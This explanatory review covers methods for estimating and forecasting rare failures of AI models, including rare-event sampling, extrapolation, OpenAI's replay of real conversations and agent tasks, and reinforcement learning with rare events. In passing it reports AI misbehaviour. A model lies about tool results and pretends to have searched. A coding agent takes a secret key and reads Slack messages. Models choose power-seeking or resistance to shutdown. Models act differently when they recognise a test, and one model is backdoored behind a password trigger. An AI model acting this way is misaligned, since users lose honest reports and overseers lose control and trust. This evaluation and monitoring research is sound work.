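Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains a copy of a language model to produce a rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, then reweights the copy's outputs. They tried it on 319 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion.

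On GPT-2 Small, the method was over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, even with the training of the copy included. Across both models and all token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the median efficiency gain was 5,670-fold. For outputs of 50 tokens, a typical estimate took 38,400 outputs for training and then about 1,100 for the estimate itself, compared with 92 million for plain sampling.

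Those last two comparisons use a loose standard of accuracy, under which 95% of estimates must be within a factor of ten of the truth. That is good enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to tell whether a new version of a model is 20% safer than the old one.

The gains were much smaller for events that needed three particular words. The largest gain was 35-fold when the words had to appear in a set order. It fell to 11-fold when any order counted, partly because the altered copy had to cover all six orders. For the more common three-word events, training the copy took more computation than it saved. A harmful answer can take far more than six forms, so these results may be a better guide to real failures than the single-token results.

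Real failures also make the copy harder to train, because training needs a signal that rises before the event has ever occurred. For a single token, the model's own probability for that token works well. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command alone. This signal would also favour attempts that lack permission, which wastes samples but does no other harm. A signal that overlooked one way of deleting the data would be worse, because the copy might hardly ever use that method and the estimate would probably be too low. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out from the weights they observe.

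In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly make random changes to an output and favour those that raise a chosen score, which avoids training a copy. They measured qualities such as readability in a model trained on simple stories, but had no independent reference values for the rarest scores. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their token events, it gave accurate estimates for moderately rare tokens but found no examples of tokens rarer than about 1 in 100,000. The method may do better with the graded scores it was designed for.

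### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

A tester can also measure the failure rate in a series of altered models and extrapolate to the original, instead of reweighting harmful outputs. Suppose the failure rate is 10% in the most altered model, 1% after undoing a quarter of the change and 0.1% after undoing half. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each quarter, it will be 1 in 100,000 in the original. The tester doesn't need to see the original fail, but must assume that the trend continues.

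Pernice and Aranguri tested this approach in May 2026 on Qwen 3 4B, using a less safe variant of the same model. They took harmful prompts that the model had refused in all 100 runs and measured how well each method picked out those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. They report needing up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling for this task. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimated probabilities, because a method could sort the prompts correctly and still give probabilities that were all ten times too high.

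Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in their test. But their proposal distribution was simply the less safe variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation is better than importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies security flaws in code written by Qwen3-8B after further training meant to make the flaws rarer. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret strings in the same amount of time whether or not they match, because an ordinary comparison can leak information through its timing. The flaw was so rare that 2,000 runs usually contained none, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had helped.

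ALE needs one batch of about 1,000 labelled outputs from an altered model. The share of failures in the batch gives one point on the trend line. The method gets the slope by calculating how quickly the probability of each failing output changes as the alteration gets stronger, then averaging the results. Choosing the strength of the alteration takes extra runs, but their outputs don't need labels. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by plain sampling, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

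The researchers also reweighted the same batches. On short expressions, where failures take essentially one form, both reweighting and extrapolation worked well, and importance sampling with a carefully chosen proposal had the smallest typical error. On longer functions, the altered model sometimes wrote different faulty programs than the original did. In one such case, the reweighted estimate was too low by a factor of 77, and the top of its 95% interval was 2% of the reference value. The estimate would have looked precise to an evaluator, with no sign that failures were missing. The extrapolated estimate for that case was 31% too high.

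Extrapolation also had large errors, including one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues stress that the straight trend is an observation with no mathematical guarantee. They suggest reporting the extrapolated figure and checking it against the reweighted one, because the two approaches depend on different assumptions. A large gap between the figures would indicate that at least one is wrong.

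### Rarity by assumption

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated the risk across all of a model's users, most of whom have no harmful intent. They used multilevel splitting, with a score learned from the internal activations of a safety classifier. Their estimates for attacks on Llama-3.1-8B differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%.

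The attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, depending on the turn of the conversation. To estimate the overall risk, the researchers multiplied that rate by an assumed share of hostile users. If 10% of attacks succeed and 1 user in 1,000 is hostile, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. The estimate is proportional to the assumed share, so if 1 user in 100 were actually hostile, the risk would be ten times higher. The calculation also treats harm from ordinary users as negligible, so it leaves out rare bad answers to innocent questions.

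SCARCE also needs labelled examples to convert its score into a probability. When the researchers switched to another style of attack and kept the old conversion, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they refitted the conversion to the new attacks, but testers can do this only for attacks they already know about.

The table compares the experiments by the rarest event whose estimated probability could be checked against a reference value, because several of the methods also produce much smaller estimates that nobody has checked.

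| Study | Event | Rarity checked | Source of ground truth | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Model chooses a given token after random input | About 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution | 1 to 4 layers |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Same | About 1 in a billion | Same | 1 to 4 layers |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, flattering or invented answer to a fixed query | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers per query, marked by another model | 1 to 14 billion parameters |
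| Yang and colleagues | Given tokens appear, or text counts as profane | 1 in a billion, for single tokens | Mostly the model's own token probabilities | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters |
| Dorman and colleagues | Extreme score for readability or similar | No independent check of the rarest scores | Plain sampling | Small model trained on simple stories |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Compliance with a harmful prompt | 1 in 100,000, for sorting prompts only | 100,000 answers per prompt, marked by another model | 4 billion parameters |
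| Reichherzer and colleagues | Security flaw in short code | A few in 100,000 | Plain sampling, checked by a program | 8 billion parameters |
| SCARCE | Successful attack by an assumed share of users | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Measured attack rate times the assumed share | 8 billion parameters |

### When another model marks the answers

Angell and colleagues had more than 15 million answers, too many for people to read, so they used a small language model as a judge. It scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport was illegal, then began to list general steps.

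A judge with a very low error rate can still distort the results when true failures are rare. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 refusals as harmful, 63% of queries that the model always refused would have at least one answer marked harmful in 10,000. An error rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B even if the model gave no harmful answers.

The results for the other models make this extreme explanation less likely. If the judge's errors were spread evenly over the queries, it wrongly marked at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo-3-7B's answers, given that model's 17.9% result. But models word their refusals differently, and the judge may find some harder to mark. Reading a sample of the answers from queries with only one or two hits in 10,000 could help check this.

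Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors, because it estimates how often the judge would mark an answer as harmful. If the judge consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out, however many samples the tester draws. Angell and colleagues point out that a capable misaligned model might also produce harm that a judge can't detect.

Yang and colleagues and Reichherzer and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing events that a program can check, but this made their tests less realistic. A program can reliably detect whether a token appears or whether code compares two strings unsafely, but not whether a paragraph of medical advice would injure someone. None of the measures fully accounts for severity either. For instance, StrongREJECT's judge scores how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, so a detailed guide to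 a minor fraud can score as high as one to a serious attack.

### Access, and longer tasks

Reweighting requires the exact probability that the tested model would have assigned to each token of an answer. Angell and colleagues also need the model's weights to build their altered version, and ALE requires full token probabilities from two related versions of the model. The company that made the model has all of these. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies has to use plain sampling, unless the company gives them deeper access.

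Even with full access, these methods would be hard to apply to AI agents. The published tests mostly cover single answers or short text. An output's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences between the altered and original models compound. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 tokens, the weights typically vary by a factor of about two. After 50,000 tokens, which a long coding task can easily exceed, they vary by a factor of several billion, and one or two runs would dominate any estimate.

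Testers could reduce the variation by altering the model only at a few critical steps, much as the Michigan driving simulations changed the traffic only at dangerous moments, but they would first have to know which steps those are. Extrapolation doesn't multiply weights, and Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to any pass-or-fail test. However, they have not shown that the trend stays straight when a failure depends on a long series of actions.

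For longer conversations, Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user's replies with another model. The estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was. An agent's mistake can also depend on both a rare situation and a rare response to it. Suppose one task in 1,000 includes a backup that has silently failed, and in that situation the agent deletes the original files once in 1,000 runs. The overall risk of such a deletion is one in a million per task. Sampling methods that start from a fixed prompt could estimate how often the agent deletes the files in that situation, provided someone had thought to include a failed backup in the test. The share of tasks with a failed backup would have to come from records of real tasks.

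## Forecasts of deployment behaviour and how they were checked

A developer can check a forecast of everyday risk by making it before release and then counting what the model does with real users. Researchers have developed two ways to make such forecasts. One measures how close a small set of test queries comes to producing a failure, then extrapolates to a much larger set. This can forecast failures rarer than any in the test, but its inventors checked it only against more test queries. The other has the new model respond to past conversations with real users. OpenAI has checked this method against real use, but it can't forecast failures too rare to appear in those conversations.

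### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

The first method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A safety test may contain 1,000 queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. If none of the 1,000 produces a harmful answer, a pass/fail count gives only a loose upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. But the queries that passed can differ in their elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces a harmful answer. One may have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another of 1 in 10 billion. Jones and colleagues use the highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest in a larger set of queries.

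They first measure each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score:

Score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. A probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of about −2.2, and a probability of 50% has a score of about 0.4. The researchers then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b

In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth-highest marks the top 1 in 100. To forecast the worst of n queries, the researchers extend the line to the score that only 1 query in n would exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

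The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel type, for which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. They support this with the fit to their data and an analogy to how regularly language models improve with more training, but they don't prove it.

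In an invented example, the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 1 in 10,000, the tenth-highest is 1 in 100 million, and the fitted line passes through both.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
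| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the number of zeros in the probability. A tester who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a harmful answer one time in ten. If users sent each of the 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be roughly 40%.

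The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the same two ranks would put the highest probability among 100,000 queries at about 1% instead of 10%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that a model would answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. They could compute this directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any answers. They divided the queries into small test sets and larger sets that represented deployment.

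Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability of the worst query. The figure was 72% in the wider set of experiments, some of which started from only 100 queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. However, the charts of these results extend down to probabilities of 1 in 10^40, where even a thousandfold error has no practical importance.

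The straight-line method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so this one tends to exaggerate the risk. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the exaggeration grew as they extrapolated further. The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it depends mostly on ordinary queries. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, and usually by more than the straight-line method's.

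The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key term. They looked at cases where no test query produced the term more than half the time but some query in the larger set did. The forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of these cases.

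Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of behaviour that doesn't depend on a malicious user. They wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions on whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. They acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in a real task.

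### Where the straight line could break

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, because the researchers generated all the queries with one program and then split them into two sets. None of the "deployment" queries came from real users. The 86% figure therefore measures how well the method works when there are more queries, but not when the queries are different. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put a more capable model to new uses.

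The line can also fail within a single distribution if the worst failures have a different cause from the near misses. The model discussed earlier, for example, misbehaves only when a prompt contains a 20-character password. Test queries without the password might have tiny elicitation probabilities that fit a straight line perfectly, but extending that line would not predict that a query with the password elicits the misbehaviour every time.

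Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating a million-fold, while the experiments covered at most about a thousand-fold. Jones and colleagues argue that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But the ten fitted points cover only one factor of ten, from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000, and the line would have to stay straight for another six factors of ten. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to predicting the temperature at the bottom of a lake from measurements near the surface. The comparison also illustrates the risk, since many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly.

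Later studies have used the approach for different purposes. Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their own estimates of each query's risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the agent instead of the forecasting method. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small group and a large one, and trains the agent so that its worst result on the large group is easier to forecast from the small one. Because the split is random, both groups again have the same distribution, so the agent could still be unpredictable on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

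### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, called Deployment Simulation, takes its queries from real use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, choose a user message in each, and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
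4. A grading model checks every response for each behaviour on a fixed list. The share of responses that show a behaviour becomes the forecast of how often it will occur after release.
5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 behaviours on its list, eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The study left out business accounts, access through other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. The test therefore excludes any failure that only an uploaded document can trigger.

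The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the only ones the researchers made without knowing the outcome. They registered the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later found and corrected two errors in the figures they compared the forecasts with, and both corrections made replay look less impressive.

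#### Increases and decreases

Replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4. All 13 involve forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

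Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe response to the extremism prompts, so this test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose about eighteenfold with one release, fell by a factor of 2.5 with the next, and then rose more than fivefold. Replay predicted the right direction all three times because a large sample of ordinary conversations contained at least a few failures to count.

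#### Predicted rates

OpenAI reports that replay's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. For GPT-5.4, replay gave a better forecast than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its overall score was slightly worse. Replay gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be.

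The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
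| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something. Replay predicted that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. A company that used these forecasts without adjustment would have underestimated the rates of harassment, hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors, among others.

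Williams and colleagues also compared the rates predicted by replay and by the difficult prompts. Replay did better for 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content. The final test gave a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones registered before release, showed no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

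#### Sources of error

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had already had. Since the model and conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay or from chance. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it.

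Changes in what users ask are harder to correct for. The rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the latest conversations, but those can't represent what users will do after a major news event or with a new feature.

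### Whether the model can tell

Replay also removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

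This experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model may not consider the question while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the model was being tested for alignment. They found such statements in 1.2–26.8% of runs on traditional alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

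These results support using replay for ordinary chat. The evidence is less reassuring for agents, whose tasks require a much more elaborate imitation of the real setting.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text of the conversation, but an agent's next step may depend on hundreds of files and tool results, many of which have changed since the original task. Williams and colleagues tested their approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tools, and the researchers gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to some network services.

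To check the result, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a figure of 47.5% for its test, and the figure in the one for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6%.

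A score near 50% shows that typical runs look realistic but gives almost no information about rare ones. Suppose a backup tool falsely reports success in one real task in 10,000, and the simulator never produces this. Even a judge that spotted every such omission would get at most about one more comparison in 10,000 right. The simulator can copy a fault that occurred in the original task, but this helps less if the new model approaches the task differently.

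GPT-6 Astra's system card (September 2026) contains an example of this kind of forecast. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, and Sol 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

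Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor catches every case.

Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. The original tasks came from several models, so some of the difference may reflect how often each model mentions tests. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either Astra or Sol mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. That supports the ranking of the two models, but it doesn't show that either model's flag rate would be the same in real work.

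OpenAI has published less evidence on whether its forecasts for agents come true. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the original tasks. They also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but their paper doesn't compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

### Failures too rare to replay

Replay is a form of plain sampling, so it loses resolution as events become rarer, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for the audit to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour has to occur about 20 times on average to be almost certain to appear at least ten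 times, which means a rate of roughly 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. The audit found nothing new, which rules out new kinds of misbehaviour only above that rate, and only if the assumption is correct.

The evidence for that assumption is limited. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a more demanding test of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. The company removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then checked how the monitor rated known cases of that kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Since OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, they could have missed a new kind of serious misbehaviour that the replay had produced.

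Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss it, but a model that handled a billion a day would fail this way about 100 times a day.

For such unsampled events, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and reweighting the results, and they cite Jones and colleagues' work as one possible technique. The two methods could be combined, with real conversations replacing the artificial queries and elicitation probabilities providing information about failures that never appeared. The main obstacle is the amount of sampling, because 10,000 answers in each of 1,000 conversations would take 10 million responses. The straight-line fit uses only the ten highest scores, so testers could reduce that number by dropping conversations that soon look safe.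 The result would be a forecast of when failures might start to appear, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* distinguishes from a precise probability for any one failure.

Neither method can forecast failures that depend on something absent from the old conversations, such as a payment tool that only the new model has. Replaying ChatGPT conversations also produces only one response at a time. It can show how the new model responds to a conversation that an older model helped create, but not how the new model would have influenced the next 20 messages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts overall, but this doesn't rule out rare failures that take many turns to develop.

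### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI also tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had shared these chats in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

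Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. They found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and those in real use, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 also revealed calculator hacking, which was new with that model, at a rate similar to that in real use. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

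About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such conversations often don't contain requests for agents to use tools or carry out long tasks. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with tools and long tasks. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour has to occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

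Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies by how often a judge model found any fault in their responses. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. This could be because everyday faults predict dangerous ones well. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that ordinary faults such as invented facts may also determine much of a model's overall Petri score. If so, the two rankings could agree closely even if neither measures how often the models fail in the rare situations that Petri was designed to test.

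## What systems learn when training contains no tail events

Leaving an event out of a test makes the estimate of risk wrong. If training also leaves it out, the system has no chance to learn how to handle it, which can raise the risk itself. This effect is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded actions.

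Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per episode (one attempt at the task), and training lasts 100,000 episodes. The chance that the event never appears is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

There is another 37% chance that it appears exactly once, and a 26% chance that it appears more often.

A single appearance of a rare event in training doesn't help much, because it contributes one update among 100,000 and later updates can overwrite it. It also gives information only about the action the system tried. If a gust of wind hits a robot and the robot leans the wrong way, the penalty makes that lean less likely next time. But if only one of ten possible responses is safe, a robot choosing at random would need ten gusts on average to try the right one.

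A larger penalty for a single disaster makes the resulting update larger, but the update is still based on one example and may not help with others. Developers often cap the size of updates to keep training stable, which also limits how much one disaster can change the system.

### Making rare events common during training

If the simulator can produce the event, developers can make it more frequent. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, raised the simulated rate of events that happen regardless of what the system does, such as a cable failure in a telecommunications network. They used importance weights to correct the learning updates for the higher rate.

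In the example above, raising the rate to 1 in 10 would give about 10,000 appearances, each with a weight of 1/10,000. Their total weight is about 1, the same as for the one appearance expected in ordinary training. The correction therefore gives the event no more influence than it should have, but spreads that influence over thousands of examples instead of letting it depend on whether the event happens to appear.

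The algorithm chooses the altered rate by estimating how much of the total expected reward or penalty comes from the rare event. In one experiment, it evaluated a plan for a network linking ten North American cities, where each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimate of the plan's value settled quickly. The ordinary method's estimates fluctuated much more and took far longer to reach the same value. On a set of small artificial problems, Frank and colleagues gave the ordinary method 2,300 times as much experience, and it still did worse.

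Their method only evaluates a fixed plan, and someone must know the event and its true rate in advance. *FIRE* (2022) later used the same kind of weights to train a system that chooses its own actions. That system moves computing services between servers that occasionally fail.

In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) trained a system and adjusted the simulator at the same time, without telling the algorithm which conditions mattered. In one standard task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the valley, which changed when the car should reverse, and multiplied the penalties by 1,000. If the car drove equally well in both kinds of episode, the rare kind would account for about 91% of the total penalty.

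Ordinary training improved the car's driving in normal episodes but hardly reduced the total penalty. OFFER learned to make the rare event occur in about 80% of episodes. With OFFER, the car improved more slowly on normal episodes but did much better overall. Ordinary training failed to deal with an event that occurs once in 100 episodes, even though that is common compared with a car crash.

Like rare-event sampling, OFFER can't help with excluded events. Changing the learning algorithm doesn't remove this limit, although it can help with rare events that do occur in training. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) found that rarity badly slowed a method that makes many small adjustments, but didn't affect one that tries out whole strategies and keeps the best.

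### Concentrating on critical situations

Near misses can give a system more examples to learn from than failures alone. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning only from crashes is statistically inefficient because there are so few, and that near misses help a system learn the boundary of safety. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that a vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% in track tests after researchers made better use of near misses in its simulated training data.

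In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a related approach to robots. They trained a small neural network, the criticality model, to score how likely a robot was to fail in a given situation. They used the scores to choose situations for training a second controller, the specialist. In use, the specialist takes over when the score passes a threshold, and the original controller handles everything else.

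One test simulated a four-legged robot, the Go2, walking over bumps and hollows. The original controller failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. The researchers also used the criticality model to focus the evaluation on dangerous terrain, then reweighted the results.

| Controller | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.58 |
| After more training on random terrain (best result) | 3.57 |
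| With specialist, after three rounds of guided training | 2.48 |
| With specialist, after six rounds | 2.43 |
| Same specialist, taking over at a lower risk score | 1.47 |

More training on random terrain barely helped, as one would expect when failures are this rare. But nearly half of the total improvement came from changing the threshold, with no further training. The random and guided versions also used different training settings, so the choice of terrain may not explain the whole difference between them. In a comparison on simulated robot arms that used the same settings for both, the guided version failed 2.34% of the time after 12 rounds and the random version 3.36%. But failures were much more common on the arms than on the Go2.

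Concentrating training on dangerous situations can make a system worse at ordinary ones. On two other sets of robot tasks, the specialist alone failed more often than the original controller, so the researchers kept both. In about 120,000 matched runs, weighted towards dangerous terrain, the final Go2 system succeeded in 681 where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded.

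### Learning from an earlier version's failures

A system usually fails more often early in training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used those early failures to find rare ones in the finished system. In one of their experiments at DeepMind, the system had to keep a simulated human body standing from a random starting pose. A typical finished version, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. An ordinary test of 300,000 episodes would still have had about a 7% chance of recording no falls.

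The researchers trained a neural network on records from the system's training to predict the risk of a fall, given the starting pose and the stage of training. They then drew many random poses, tested the finished system on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the system fell. This typically took 33 episodes, and the method found failures about 3,100 times faster than plain sampling.

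Measuring how often the system fell was harder than finding one fall. With the predictor, estimating the true rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

The method works best if the same poses are dangerous for every version of the system. Uesato and colleagues describe the ideal case as:

P(failure | pose, version) = danger of the pose × weakness of the version

The early versions then show which poses are most dangerous, even though they fall much more often than the final version. The researchers acknowledge that real systems don't fit this formula exactly, and that the method is insufficient if the final version's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions.

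Training can cause that mismatch. A system may learn to handle the cases in which it failed without fixing the wider problem. The researchers reran one of the five humanoid systems from every starting pose that had led to a fall in training. It didn't fall from any of them, but it could still fall from other poses.

The transfer should also fail when a more skilled system does things that earlier versions couldn't. For example, a humanoid that has learned to recover its balance with a quick sidestep might trip over its own feet in a pose where a clumsier version would have stayed still.

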